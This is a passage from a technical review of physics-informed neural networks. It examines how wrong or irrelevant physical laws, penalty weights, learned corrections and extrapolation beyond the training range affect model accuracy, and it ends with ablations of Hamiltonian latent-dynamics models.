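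A better check uses the fact that a network trained on the wrong equation approximately solves it. For the coffee, write the residual as A − kB, where A is the slope du/dt and B is −u. With the curve held fixed, the sum of squared residuals is a quadratic function of k, and its minimum is at

k̂ = (A · B)/(B · B)

The dot means multiplying the two quantities at each point and summing the results. For the curve 60e^(−0.5t), A equals 0.5B everywhere, so k̂ is exactly 0.5. Anyone whose documents give k as 1 would see that something was wrong, without retraining the model or taking any measurements.

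The formula returns a number for any curve, even one that obeys no cooling law. For the parabola that fitted the three thermometer readings, the three collocation points give A · B = 1,290 and B · B = 1,779, so k̂ is 0.73. To show when such a number is meaningless, McShannon and Dietrich calculate a normalised residual,

ρ = |A − k̂B|² / |A|²

which is the share of A that no choice of k can explain. It is 0 for the exponential and 0.60 for the parabola.

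With this formula, cavity networks trained at Re = 150 but documented as Re = 100 gave estimates between 149 and 152, while networks trained at the documented Re = 100 gave 99 to 103. One of the six failed checks fitted the same coefficient to the frozen network by gradient descent and returned a value close to the starting point. The formula gives the exact minimum of the same quantity, so that check failed because the search did not find the minimum, not because the network had absorbed the signal, as the earlier paper concluded.

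McShannon and Dietrich then measured how small an error the method can detect. They trained 300 correct networks on Burgers' equation and estimated the uncertainty of each coefficient by dividing the domain into 64 tiles and recalculating the coefficient with random selections of tiles. They flagged a network if its estimate was more than 2.576 standard errors from the documented value, a threshold that should give 1 percent false alarms.

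| Networks | Flagged after ordinary training | Flagged after longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct coefficient | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| Wrong by 1 percent | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Wrong by 2 percent | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

These figures apply only to Burgers' equation. In other problems, accuracy depends on how well the network satisfies the equation it is trained on. In the cavity, the velocity jumps at the corners, where the sliding lid meets the still walls, and a smooth network cannot reproduce that jump. Smoothing the lid's speed near the corners cut the error in the recovered coefficient from 11.9 percent to 0.085 percent.

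The method also works only for a coefficient that enters the residual linearly, and it fails when the same mistake also appears outside the loss. McShannon and Dietrich showed this with the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos equation, a one-dimensional model whose solutions become infinitely steep in finite time. The rate at which this happens appears in the equation, and they also built it into the network's architecture. When only the equation had the wrong rate, the formula recovered a little under half of the error, because the architecture pulled the network towards the right rate. The normalised residual was more sensitive and revealed an error of 0.2 percent. When the equation and the architecture had the same wrong rate, neither measure revealed errors of up to 2 percent.

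A more basic limit is that the formula only compares the network with its documentation. It can catch a typing error or a mistaken unit. But if scientists document a wrong coefficient that they believe is right, the network will match the document and pass, so they need measurements to find the mistake.

### When measurements and equation disagree

*Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* calls a problem misspecified when no solution satisfies both the equation and the real-world data. By that definition, the networks with wrong coefficients were trained on well-specified problems, since nothing in their training contradicted the equation. Once there are readings throughout the domain, no solution can satisfy both a false law and the data, and the loss levels off above zero. The same happens when the law is right and the readings are wrong, so the loss does not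 show which of the two is wrong.

Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, studied the case of faulty readings. They kept Burgers' equation correct and corrupted the data by a controlled amount. If a reading is too high by ε, its squared error is

(u + ε − û)² = (u − û)² + 2ε(u − û) + ε²

where u is the true value and û the model's output. The last term is a constant. The middle term moves the minimum away from the truth and towards the reading. The true solution has no residual but now has a data error of ε², and some compromise between the law and the readings has a lower total. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues call the resulting limit on accuracy a consistency barrier.

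The faulty readings came from solving the equation on grids of different fineness, since a coarse grid gives a systematically wrong solution. Each network had four readings, one boundary value and 1,000 collocation points. The solution on the coarsest grid had a typical error of 0.28, and the network trained on readings from it had an error of 0.097. On the middle grid, the errors were 0.0019 for the solution and 0.0010 for the network. With readings from the finest grid, the network's error was about 0.000005, the same as with exact readings.

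"Barrier" is a slightly misleading word because a model's error can be smaller than its training data's. The network trained on the coarsest data ended up with only a third of that data's error. The limit also depends on the relative weights of the two terms, which this procedure adjusted during training. When the law is correct and the readings are faulty, a larger penalty weight makes the model more accurate. It has the opposite effect when the law is badly wrong and the readings are good.

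Errors in the test data can also reverse the ranking of two models. In a version of the experiment with a range of viscosities, the network trained on exact values scored slightly worse than the one trained on the finest simulated values. The test data were also simulated and contained the same small errors.

### A wrong law compared with no law

A modeller who doubts a law can also leave it out, so a model with a false law should be compared with one that has no law. Liu, Zhu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Multi-resolution partial differential equations preserved learning framework for spatiotemporal dynamics* (2022). Their model predicts a system's next state from its current one, and it includes a known equation in its architecture rather than its loss. A fixed part of the network calculates the equation's terms on a coarse grid, and a trainable part supplies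 the rest.

When the equation was right, the model did much better than an ordinary network with the same trainable part. Leaving out true terms did little harm. In a system where substances spread and react, a model with only the spreading term built in had nearly the same average error as one with the full equation. The researchers then built an unrelated reaction term into a model trained on Burgers' equation. This model did worse than the ordinary network, although its errors varied less between test cases. That agrees with the tank example, where enforcing a false law reduced the variance and added bias.

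This experiment had no penalty weight to turn down, so the trainable part would have had to learn to cancel the wrong term. It evidently did not do so completely, even though the network was free to adjust.

Dandekar and Panat reported far greater damage at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained 270 models on a chemical system of the same reaction-diffusion type, varying the noise and the amount of data. Writing an incorrect term into the equations raised the forecast error by a factor of up to 6,400, whereas learning that term from data raised it by a factor of 1.7. The larger figure is a worst case, and these models had their equations hard-coded, so a soft penalty should do less damage.

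### Learning a correction to the equation

A modeller who doubts a law can keep it and learn what is missing from it. Zou, Meng and Karniadakis (2024) did this for physics-informed networks by adding a second network for the discrepancy between the assumed equation and the real process, and training both networks together. If a cup cools at k = 1 but the assumed law has k = 0.5, the corrected residual is du/dt + 0.5u + s(t), and the right correction is s = 0.5u. An older approach, which *Deep learning for model correction of dynamical systems with data scarcity* (2024) describes, leaves the equation unchanged and adds a learned correction to the imperfect model's prediction of the next state.

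Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, extended the method to models that solve a whole family of problems. They use a DeepONet, a network that takes a function as input, such as the initial velocity at every point, and returns the solution at any chosen place and time. They connect two of these in series. For Burgers' equation, each round of training goes as follows:

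1. The first DeepONet takes the initial velocity at 101 points and outputs a predicted solution.
2. The program puts that prediction into the wrong equation and calculates the residual on a grid of 101 by 101 collocation points.
3. The second DeepONet takes the initial velocity and the predicted solution, sampled on a 51 by 51 grid, and outputs a correction at each collocation point.
4. The program adds the correction to the residual, squares the sum and averages it. This is the physics loss.
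5. It adds the weighted data loss, which measures how far the predicted solution is from the readings and the initial and boundary values.
6. The optimiser adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

The correction never changes a prediction directly. Its purpose is to stop the wrong equation from pulling the first network away from the data.

Ma and colleagues compared four models on simulated data: one with the correct law, one with a wrong law, one with no law, and one with the wrong law and a learned correction. For Burgers' equation, they tried three wrong laws. The first added a spurious term, 10u³, the second omitted advection (the fluid carrying its own velocity along), and the third omitted viscosity. For the cavity, the wrong law assumed constant viscosity in a fluid that thickens when stirred. For a compressed elastic beam, they used equations that hold only for small deformations.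 The table gives the errors as percentages of the size of the solution.

| Test | Correct law | Wrong law | No law | Wrong law with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion and reaction | 0.09 | 161 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Burgers, spurious term | 0.79 | 14.2 | 2.07 | 0.99 |
| Burgers, no advection | 0.79 | 8.0 | 2.07 | 1.01 |
| Burgers, no viscosity | 0.79 | 6.6 | 2.07 | 0.95 |
| Cavity, horizontal velocity | 0.66 | 22.1 | 1.77 | 0.82 |
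| Compressed beam | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

In every test, models trained with the wrong law did worse than models trained with no law, by factors of about 3 to 450. The largest factor comes from a drastic mistake, leaving out the u that multiplies the reaction rate in the true equation. Because u is small, this omission makes the term several times too large. The gap also depends on the penalty weight, and careful tuning could have removed most of it.

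In each row of the table, the error with the correction was about half that of the model with no law. For the cavity's vertical velocity, which is not in the table, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

### What a corrected law still rules out

If the correction can take any value at any time, the law has no effect. For example, with k = 0.5, the coffee parabola's residuals at the three collocation points are −23.5, −4.5 and 30.5. Corrections of 23.5, 4.5 and −30.5 cancel them, so the parabola, which fits the readings perfectly, has no penalty even though it still predicts that the coffee will warm up.

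The law again constrains the model to some extent if the correction can depend only on temperature and must be the same function for all cups. The parabola passes through 17 degrees twice. At about 1.1 hours it is falling by 22 degrees an hour, which requires a correction of 13.5, and at 2.5 hours it is rising by 22 degrees an hour, which requires −30.5. No single function of temperature can give both values, so the penalty rules out the parabola again.

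However, the equation's only contribution here is the assumption that the coffee's rate of cooling depends on its temperature alone. The value k = 0.5 doesn't help, because a correction that can be any function of temperature can change 0.5u to 1u or 3u equally well. In practice, a modeller usually also discourages large or complicated corrections, and then it does matter how close the original law is to the true one. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) makes the related point that without prior information about the spatial scale of the discrepancy, and possibly its timescale, the data will not determine the solution.

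Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, also warn that several different corrected equations may fit sparse or noisy data about equally well. They therefore report the uncertainty of both the correction and the solution. The problem appears in the Burgers tests by Ma and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors, Ling Guo and Hao Wu, with this one. The corrected models' solutions were within about 1 percent of the truth, but the learned corrections were wrong by 19 to 25 percent. For the spurious term 10u³, a 1 percent error in u explains an error of only about 3 percent in the correction, so the correction was probably also absorbing errors in the predicted slopes. Modellers therefore need further evidence before treating such a correction as the missing physics.

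It is also unclear how much the original law contributed to the gain over the model with no law. Without a correction, the three wrong versions of Burgers' equation gave errors from 6.6 to 14.2 percent. With a correction, all three gave errors close to 1 percent. If the content of the law mattered a great deal, we would expect the worse laws to give worse corrected models. The benefit may come largely from what the three versions share, such as the rate of change in time, or from making the solutions obey some common equation. A control that corrects a meaningless law could settle this, but Ma and colleagues did not include one. Hydrologists have used similar placebo constraints in river models.

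### False laws and irrelevant laws

These experiments measure the effect of a false law well, because the experimenter knows exactly what is false and by how much. But they all test the model only on the quantity that the equation describes, so they cannot measure the effect of a law that is true but irrelevant.

The same technique could test for irrelevance if the experimenter also scored the model on a different target. Suppose the engineer with the two tanks replaces the law θ₁ = θ₂ with the arbitrary law θ₁ = θ₂ + 3. The predicted flow through the pipe changes, but the predicted total water stays the same. If a model predicts a target equally well with a true law and a corrupted one, the content of the law is not helping it predict that target.

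A learned correction would not help in that situation. It adjusts the law to fit measurements of the quantity the law describes. A true law already fits them, so the right correction is zero and the prediction of the other target does not change.

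## Experiments outside the training range

Collocation points can cover conditions that nobody has measured, but the loss penalises violations of the law only at those points. After training, the network makes predictions without the equation, having learned to satisfy it approximately at those points.

In the coffee example, a network can have zero loss and still be wrong outside the range of its collocation points. Suppose these points cover the first two hours, and the network learns the curve 60e^(−t) for that period and 60e^(−t) + (t − 2)³ afterwards. The two pieces join smoothly, the starting temperature is right and the residual is zero at every collocation point, so the loss is zero. At five hours, however, the curve is 27 degrees above room temperature, while the coffee is only 0.4 degrees above it. Adding a single collocation point at five hours would rule this curve out, because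 its residual there is 54.

To predict correctly at five hours without such a point, the model needs something that links the later period to the earlier one. A hard constraint of the form Ae^(−t) does this completely. Training on many related problems may do it partly, if the new problem is similar enough to them. The results depend on whether the new conditions involve a later time or another place, a different input or coefficient, or a different equation.

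### Later times and other places

The basic tests date from 2023 and used networks that each learned one solution of one equation. In *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain*, Bonfanti, Santana and colleagues (2023) used a one-dimensional Poisson equation, which sets the second derivative of the solution equal to a known source term. They divided an interval into thirds and trained 100 networks on each third. The networks were very accurate inside their own third and just past its edges, but further out they soon departed from the true solution and from one another.

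Bonfanti and colleagues then measured how far past the edge of the training region the error stayed below 0.001. The networks generally failed to stay below this threshold over a stretch a quarter as long as the training region, except when that region was very small. Once there were enough collocation points to learn the solution, adding more inside the region made no significant difference. Very wide networks overshot beyond the edge, and deep ones flattened out to a constant.

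The networks probably could not have done better, because the source term varies from place to place and entered training only at the collocation points. A network trained on the left third therefore had no direct information about the source in the other two thirds.

Extrapolating in time is a more favourable case, because the same equation often still holds after the training period. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks on four equations up to time 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. The error grew exponentially after 0.5 for all four, but from very different levels. For Burgers' equation, the average error was 0.003 in the training period and 0.53 after it. For a diffusion equation and a diffusion-reaction equation, the predictions stayed close to the true solution up to time 1.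 Larger networks, longer training and more collocation points in the training period did not improve extrapolation.

The difference seems to come from whether the solution changes shape over time. At any moment, the solution is a sum of waves of different frequencies. In the two diffusion problems, every wave shrinks by the same factor, so the solution gets lower but keeps its shape. In the two harder problems, the relative sizes of the waves change over time, so the shape changes too.

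Earlier researchers had suspected that high frequencies themselves cause extrapolation to fail. To test this, Fesser and colleagues constructed equations whose solutions contain up to 20 frequency components that all shrink together, and large enough networks extrapolated well on these. A network designed to make high frequencies easier to learn did no better than the standard one on Burgers' equation, with errors between 0.54 and 0.80.

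However, the two diffusion problems were unusually easy. Each has a source term that makes the exact solution a fixed shape multiplied by e^(−t), whereas in ordinary diffusion high frequencies decay faster than low ones. A network that has learned e^(−t) up to t = 0.5 may stay close to it until t = 1 because the network is smooth, so these successes are weak evidence that the law helped.

The concern about frequencies also applies to newer models that learn whole families of solutions. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) describes how such models can do very well on ordinary test data but fail when most of a new input's energy is in frequencies that the training data barely constrained.

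Fesser and colleagues also tried to improve extrapolation by training on related problems first. They trained one network on Burgers' equation with three different viscosities, froze everything but its last layer, and retrained that layer for a fourth viscosity. Compared with training from scratch, this reduced the error in the later period by 51 percent on average, even though the initial training covered only the early period. When the initial training also had collocation points in the later period, the reduction was 82 percent. Both versions fitted the early period less well than the network trained from scratch.

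### Training that fails on a correct law

Even when the collocation points cover the new conditions, training may not find the solution. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the equation for a wave that moves at a constant speed. The equation was correct, and the collocation points covered the whole test region. The network's relative error was about 1 percent at wave speeds of 1 and 10, but 75 percent at a speed of 20 and 90 percent at 30. The kernel method of Doumèche and colleagues later succeeded on the same kind of equation.

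Krishnapriyan and colleagues then trained the same network in stages, starting with a slow wave and using the weights from each stage to start training on a faster one. This reduced the error at a speed of 30 to 2 percent, so the network had already been able to represent the solution. Changing the penalty weight affected the error but did not solve the problem. In a reaction-diffusion problem, training on one short stretch of time after another reduced the error from 94 percent to 2 percent.

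The final loss can help to distinguish failed training from a problem with the equation or the collocation points. If the law is correct and no data contradict it, the true solution has a loss of zero, so a high final loss means that training failed. This happened for fast waves, where the optimiser got stuck at a high loss, although someone who had tested only speeds of 10 and 30 might have concluded that the law stops being useful there. The cubic coffee curve has a loss of zero, so the fault lies in where the collocation points were placed. The networks with a wrong coefficient in the previous section mostly reached a low loss, so the fault lies in the equation. Noisy measurements make the diagnosis harder because the loss never reaches zero.

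### New inputs and new coefficients

A network that learns one solution needs retraining for every new case. Neural operators, such as the DeepONets in the correction experiments, avoid this by taking a description of the case as their input. The Fourier neural operator, another kind, breaks its input into waves and learns to transform the low-frequency ones.

An operator's residual can be calculated during training for any input, even if nobody has computed the solution. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021), which first combined a Fourier neural operator with a residual penalty, reported that adding such unlabelled inputs consistently reduced the error on new inputs.

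In *Can Physics-Informed Training Improve Neural-Operator Data Efficiency?*, a student research project at Delft University of Technology, Campos Vilar (2026) trained the same Fourier neural operator with and without the penalty on Darcy flow (the seepage of water through porous ground) and Burgers' equation. Within the training range, the model needed many fewer labelled examples with the penalty. On Darcy flow, 200 examples with the penalty gave an error of 0.111, compared with 0.132 for 2,000 examples without it. On Burgers' equation, 500 examples with the penalty gave clearly better results than 1,000 without it.

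Campos Vilar then changed one coefficient in each equation without retraining the models. The table gives the relative errors of the models trained on all the labelled examples.

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow, same forcing | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| Darcy flow, a tenth of the forcing | 7.89 | 7.84 |
| Burgers, same viscosity | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| Burgers, a tenth of the viscosity | 0.194 | 0.147 |

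The models could not pass the Darcy test, because the test changed the forcing and the forcing was not one of their inputs. The forcing sets the overall size of the solution, so a tenth of the forcing should give about a tenth of the pressure. A model that kept returning the exact solution for the old forcing would have a relative error of about 9. The measured errors were somewhat lower and rose slightly with more training data, as expected if the models were getting closer to the old solution. The penalised model's residual under the new forcing was over 100 times smaller than the other model's, although its predictions were equally bad.

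The viscosity was not an input to the Burgers model either, but lowering it changes the solution less. At the lower viscosity, the penalty still reduced the error by 24 percent, compared with 57 percent at the original viscosity. The models with and without the penalty had the same residual under the new viscosity, so the penalised model did not satisfy the new equation any better. Its error was probably lower because it had learned more accurately what the old and new solutions have in common.

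The results within the training range also contradict the usual expectation that a law helps most when labels are scarce. On Darcy flow, the penalty reduced the error by 12 percent with 20 labelled examples and by 51 percent with 2,000. Campos Vilar suggests that the network must learn the general form of the solution from labels before the residual can refine it. A simpler explanation may be that the penalty seems to have covered only the labelled inputs, so fewer labels also meant fewer inputs at which it enforced the law.

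Training on the Darcy residual alone, without labels, gave an error of 0.98, about the same as predicting zero everywhere. The equation and its boundary values fully determine the pressure, so this looks like another training failure. Too large a penalty weight also increased the error. With 20 labelled examples, weighting the residual as heavily as the data gave an error of 0.475, twice the error without the penalty.

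### Reading a table of penalty weights

In *NSNO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) published fuller results for different weights. Their neural operator solves the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, such as sound, passing through an uneven medium. They trained it on 1,000 examples at each of six weights, then tested it on new examples of the same kind and on examples with rougher source terms. Errors are percentages of the size of the solution, and the last column divides the error on rougher sources by the ordinary test error.

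| Penalty weight | Training error | Test error | Error on rougher sources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09 | 8.85 | 11.64 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 2.57 | 1.49 |
| 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 2.65 | 1.58 |
| 0.15 | 1.89 | 2.21 | 3.01 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 1.34 |

With no penalty, the test error is nearly three times the training error, a typical sign of overfitting. A weight of 0.01 removes most of that gap. The best weight is 0.05, and beyond it all three errors rise. In the tank example, a penalty could do harm only if the law was false. Here the law is correct, and the exact solution should nearly minimise both parts of the loss at any weight, so the rise probably comes from harder optimisation. The optimum is fairly flat, since even at the largest weight the test error is just over a quarter of its value without a penalty.

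The training error is lowest at the same weight. A regulariser normally worsens the fit to the training data, but here the penalty improved it, so it must have made training more effective as well as discouraging overfitting.

Chen and colleagues note that error increases less from the test set to the rougher sources with the penalty, and take this as a sign of better generalisation. In absolute terms the increase shrinks from 2.8 to 0.9 points at the best weight, but as a proportion it grows from 32 to 57 percent. The penalised model is far more accurate on the rougher sources, but only because it was already more accurate on the familiar ones. In the Delft comparison on Burgers' equation, the benefit of the penalty also carried over to the new viscosity but became smaller.

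### How far the advantage lasts

In *Residuals Are Not Enough*, Kotchourko, Totounferoush and colleagues (2025) studied foundation models for differential equations, which are large networks that learn from simulated solutions of several equations and that users then adapt to their own problems. They trained Fourier neural operators on three equations, with and without a residual penalty, and tested them on the same equations with coefficients further and further from the training range. Unlike the Delft models, these operators received the coefficient as an input. The relative errors for two of the equations were as follows.

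| Coefficients | Poisson, no penalty | Poisson, penalty | Advection-diffusion, no penalty | Advection-diffusion, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0068 | 0.0025 |
| Slight shift | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Medium shift | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| Large shift | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.89 | 4.14 |

Inside the training range, the penalty reduced the error by a factor of about 3 to 5. It still helped with slight shifts, but these overlap the training range. For Poisson's equation, for example, training used diffusion coefficients from 1 to 5 and the slightly shifted test used 2.5 to 7.5. When the coefficients were entirely outside the training range, the penalised model did worse than the unpenalised one on both Poisson's equation and advection-diffusion. With the largest shift in advection-diffusion, its error was more than twice that of the unpenalised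 model and four times the error from predicting zero. On the Helmholtz equation, the two models were about equally poor for medium and large shifts.

The residual was calculated only for coefficients in the training range, so the law did not constrain the model outside it. This explains why the penalty did not help there, but not why it made the error worse. The penalised model may have fitted the coefficient's effect more tightly within the range, in a form that grows quickly outside it. Kotchourko and colleagues could have tested whether coverage was the problem by calculating the residual for larger coefficients too, without any new simulations.

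### New equations

Models trained with a physics-informed penalty and models trained on data alone were adapted to equations absent from the original training, including a reaction-diffusion equation and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In the more complex cases, the models trained with the penalty did no better than those trained on data alone, and sometimes did worse. The adaptation used only labelled solutions, so the law of the new problem never entered the loss. Any benefit from the penalty had to come from what the network had learned from the laws of other problems.

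In *Physics-Informed Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for Partial Differential Equations*, Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026) applied the penalty during adaptation instead. They started from Poseidon, a foundation model trained on fluid flows, and adapted it to Poisson's equation in two dimensions. The labelled examples had source terms made of smooth round blobs. They tested the adapted model on 240 more examples with blobs and on 50 with very different sources, such as checkerboards, spirals and stripes.

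One experiment compared three ways of adapting Poseidon. The first used labelled solutions, and the second used only the residual, calculated for the same blob-shaped sources. The third, a hybrid, used both and also calculated the residual for a continual supply of new, unlabelled sources. On tests with blob-shaped sources, the hybrid needed one labelled solution to match what adaptation on labels alone achieved with at least 32.

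The hybrid was the only version that predicted well on the unfamiliar shapes after training with a single labelled example, and it was sometimes more accurate on them than on the blobs. This was because its unlabelled training sources were the same kinds of shapes as those in the test, so it had seen checkerboards and spirals but not their solutions. Adding more labelled blobs hardly improved its predictions for the unfamiliar shapes, probably because blobs then made up a larger share of its training.

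The version trained only on the residual of blob-shaped sources used the same correct law, but it predicted the unfamiliar shapes poorly when it had a single source to learn from. This supports the idea that coverage matters more than the presence of the law. However, the comparison is confounded because the hybrid also had a labelled solution and saw far more sources. Training a hybrid on an equally large number of unlabelled blobs would have separated the effect of seeing more sources from that of seeing relevant shapes.

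### Solving the equation again for each new case

A model can also use the governing equation after training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called NOVA. The method trains a network on labelled solutions, then keeps only the layers before the last one, which provide a set of learned functions. For each new problem, it calculates new last-layer weights to find the combination of these functions that best satisfies the new equation and its boundary and initial conditions. This calculation is fast because it is a least-squares problem, and it needs no labels.

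For the coffee, suppose training has produced two building blocks, e^(−t) and e^(−2t). A thin mug has k = 2, and its coffee starts at 60 degrees above room temperature. The combination ae^(−t) + be^(−2t) has a residual of ae^(−t), so minimising the residual gives a = 0, and the starting temperature then gives b = 60. This is the exact solution. For a mug with k = 1.5, no combination is exact. The one that starts at 60 and has the smallest squared residual is about 25e^(−t) + 35e^(−2t), which stays within about 1 degree of the true temperature. The method can therefore handle new coefficients, but the building blocks limit its accuracy.

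Wei and colleagues tested NOVA on several kinds of shift:

- In a diffusion-reaction problem, training used random starting patterns and the test used regular geometric ones. NOVA's typical error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of two purely data-driven networks rose by orders of magnitude.
- In a fluid-flow problem, training used channels with one to three inlets and the test used four. NOVA remained accurate, but the data-driven network's predictions were no longer meaningful.
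- In a heat problem with new source terms, NOVA's error was more than 10 times lower than the data-driven network's in one case and more than 100 times lower in two others.

Across all the tests outside the training range, NOVA's error was on average 99 times lower than that of the data-driven models. This is by far the largest gain from a law in any of these experiments, but NOVA received the new equation at test time and the data-driven networks did not. A conventional numerical solver also receives the equation, and NOVA is in some ways closer to such a solver than to a network with a penalty in its training loss. NOVA's results show that a law is very useful if a model can apply it to the new case, but not that training with a residual penalty produces a network that extrapolates.

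The results also depended on how the architecture was chosen. NOVA searched through 200 network architectures and kept the one that performed best after its last layer had been adapted to held-out problems. Choosing the architecture with the lowest training error instead, and adapting its last layer in the same way, gave significantly worse results.

### Why the results differ

The large gains outside the training range came from experiments that calculated the residual on the same kind of case as the test, either during training (the hybrid version of Poseidon) or afterwards (NOVA). When the residual covered only the original range, the penalty helped with modest shifts but made no difference or did harm with large ones. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this pattern entirely to the range the residual covered, but the pattern fits the mechanism in the coffee example.

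The size of a shift is hard to compare between studies. A tenfold change in viscosity degraded predictions less in the Delft project than a two- to threefold change in a coefficient did in some of Kotchourko and colleagues' tests. The effect depends on how much the solution changes and whether any of the model's inputs carries information about the change.

The studies also differed in how much information they gave the baselines. Campos Vilar, Chen and colleagues, and Kotchourko and colleagues gave both models the same labelled data, so their comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty fairly well. Medvedev and colleagues gave the hybrid model unlabelled sources that the label-only version could not have used. Being able to use such data is a real advantage of having a law, but their comparison measures the law together with advance knowledge of the test inputs. Engineers can often list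 the shapes or coefficients they will need, but climate scientists cannot list future conditions as easily.

Unequal tuning probably matters less. Medvedev and colleagues kept the training settings that Poseidon's developers designed for labelled data, which should, if anything, favour the label-only version. Wei and colleagues ran a similar architecture search for their main data-driven baseline. The Delft project's baseline had about twice the error of a published Fourier neural operator on the same Darcy task, but it was trained on 2,000 examples, while the published model was trained on roughly 9,000. With the penalty, the Delft model reached the published accuracy using the smaller set.

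## Ablations of latent-dynamics models: which part of the physics does the work

A physical law built into the rule that moves a model forward in time applies at every later step, whereas a residual penalty acts only at its collocation points. Many latent-dynamics models build in laws this way, and some predict much further ahead than unconstrained models. But such a rule usually combines several assumptions, and the gain may come from only one of them. Researchers run ablations to find out which, removing one component of a model and measuring what changes.

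### Three families of transition rule

In a latent-dynamics model, an encoder computes the latent state from recent observations, such as video frames, and a transition rule predicts later states from it. A decoder often then turns each predicted state back into an observation. The modeller can restrict the transition rule to a family of equations and let a neural network learn the rest.

| Family | Equations | What the network learns |
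|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary differential equation (a neural ODE) | ds/dt = F(s) | The rate of change F of the whole state |
| Second-order | dq/dt = v, dv/dt = A(q, v) | The acceleration A |
| Hamiltonian | dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q | A single energy function H(q, p) |

Here s is the whole state, q stands for positions, v for velocities and p for momenta. The equations in the last row are Hamilton's equations, in which one function determines both rates of change. For a pendulum whose mass, length and gravity all equal 1, that function is

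H = p²/2 + 1 − cos q

where q is the angle from the vertical. Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −sin q. The energy changes at the rate sin q · dq/dt + p · dp/dt, which is p sin q − p sin q = 0. A pendulum that starts at rest in the horizontal position has an energy of 1 and keeps swinging back up to horizontal forever.

The same cancellation happens whatever function the network learns for H. Hamilton's equations also preserve area. If we follow every point in a patch of starting angles and momenta, the patch changes shape but keeps the same area. Mathematicians call the general version of this property symplectic structure.

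Friction breaks both rules. With drag, dp/dt = −sin q − 0.05p, and the energy falls at the rate 0.05p². The patch shrinks to 37 percent of its area in 20 time units, or about three full swings, because pendulums with different starts all approach rest. No choice of H can reproduce this. H would have to stay constant along each path, and nearly all paths end at the same resting point, so H would have the same value everywhere. Its derivatives would then be zero and nothing would move. The second-order family can include friction in the acceleration, as A = −sin q − 0.05v.

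This argument assumes a state with only two variables. A larger latent state could imitate friction by moving energy into variables that the decoder does not use, much as real friction turns motion into heat. The Hamiltonian constraint is therefore weaker on a latent state than on measured positions and momenta.

### Learning the state from images

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced Hamiltonian neural networks in 2019. Many variants followed, but their developers rarely tested them on the same data. In *Which priors matter?*, Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021) compared the main types on 17 simulated datasets, including springs, pendulums, orbiting bodies, molecules, a camera moving around a room and players adapting to each other in simple games. All models had the same kind of encoder and decoder, and the physics-based and neural ODE models differed only in the transition rule.

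Each of these models inferred a state from 5 images and learned to reproduce the next 60. Botev and colleagues then ran each model for 256 to 1,000 steps and recorded when its images first differed from the true images by more than a set threshold. The table gives that time as a fraction of the full run, so 1 is a perfect score. The last column shows results for a model that adds a learned change to the state at each discrete step.

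| Dataset | Hamiltonian | Neural ODE | Neural ODE trained forwards and backwards | Discrete steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spring with friction and varied colours | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Pendulum | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Matching pennies (a game) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Across all the datasets, the Hamiltonian model ranked well below the plain neural ODE, and the neural ODE trained in both directions ranked best. Friction may explain the Hamiltonian model's low score on the second row, but not its score on the two orbiting bodies, which conserve energy. On those, it fitted the training images slightly better than the neural ODE, with an error of 0.21 compared with 0.33, so the problem arose after the training period. On the camera datasets, its training error was already well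 above the neural ODE's. A true law therefore failed to help both where the model fitted the training data well and where it fitted them badly.

The discrete model's score on the orbiting bodies fell from 0.98 to 0.29 when it predicted the whole next state instead of the change in state, a choice that involves no physical law.

The Hamiltonian model had one clear advantage, which was that it could simulate a spring backwards in time for the whole test, while the neural ODE trained only forwards failed immediately. Training the neural ODE in both directions raised its backward score from 0 to 0.91, so training on the relevant conditions provided most of the benefit of the physical structure.

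Moderate differences in these scores are not reliable. The search over training settings was small, and each score comes from the best run. The published spread measures variation across test trajectories, not across repeated training runs. Botev and colleagues leave open whether the Hamiltonian models needed a different optimiser or architecture.

### Taking a Hamiltonian network apart

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, gave their models the positions and momenta directly, which removes the encoder as a source of error. They tested mainly on chains of pendulums and pendulums on springs, all without friction, and measured prediction error over runs 20 times as long as those in training. Hamiltonian networks beat neural ODEs on these systems, and the researchers separated four possible reasons.

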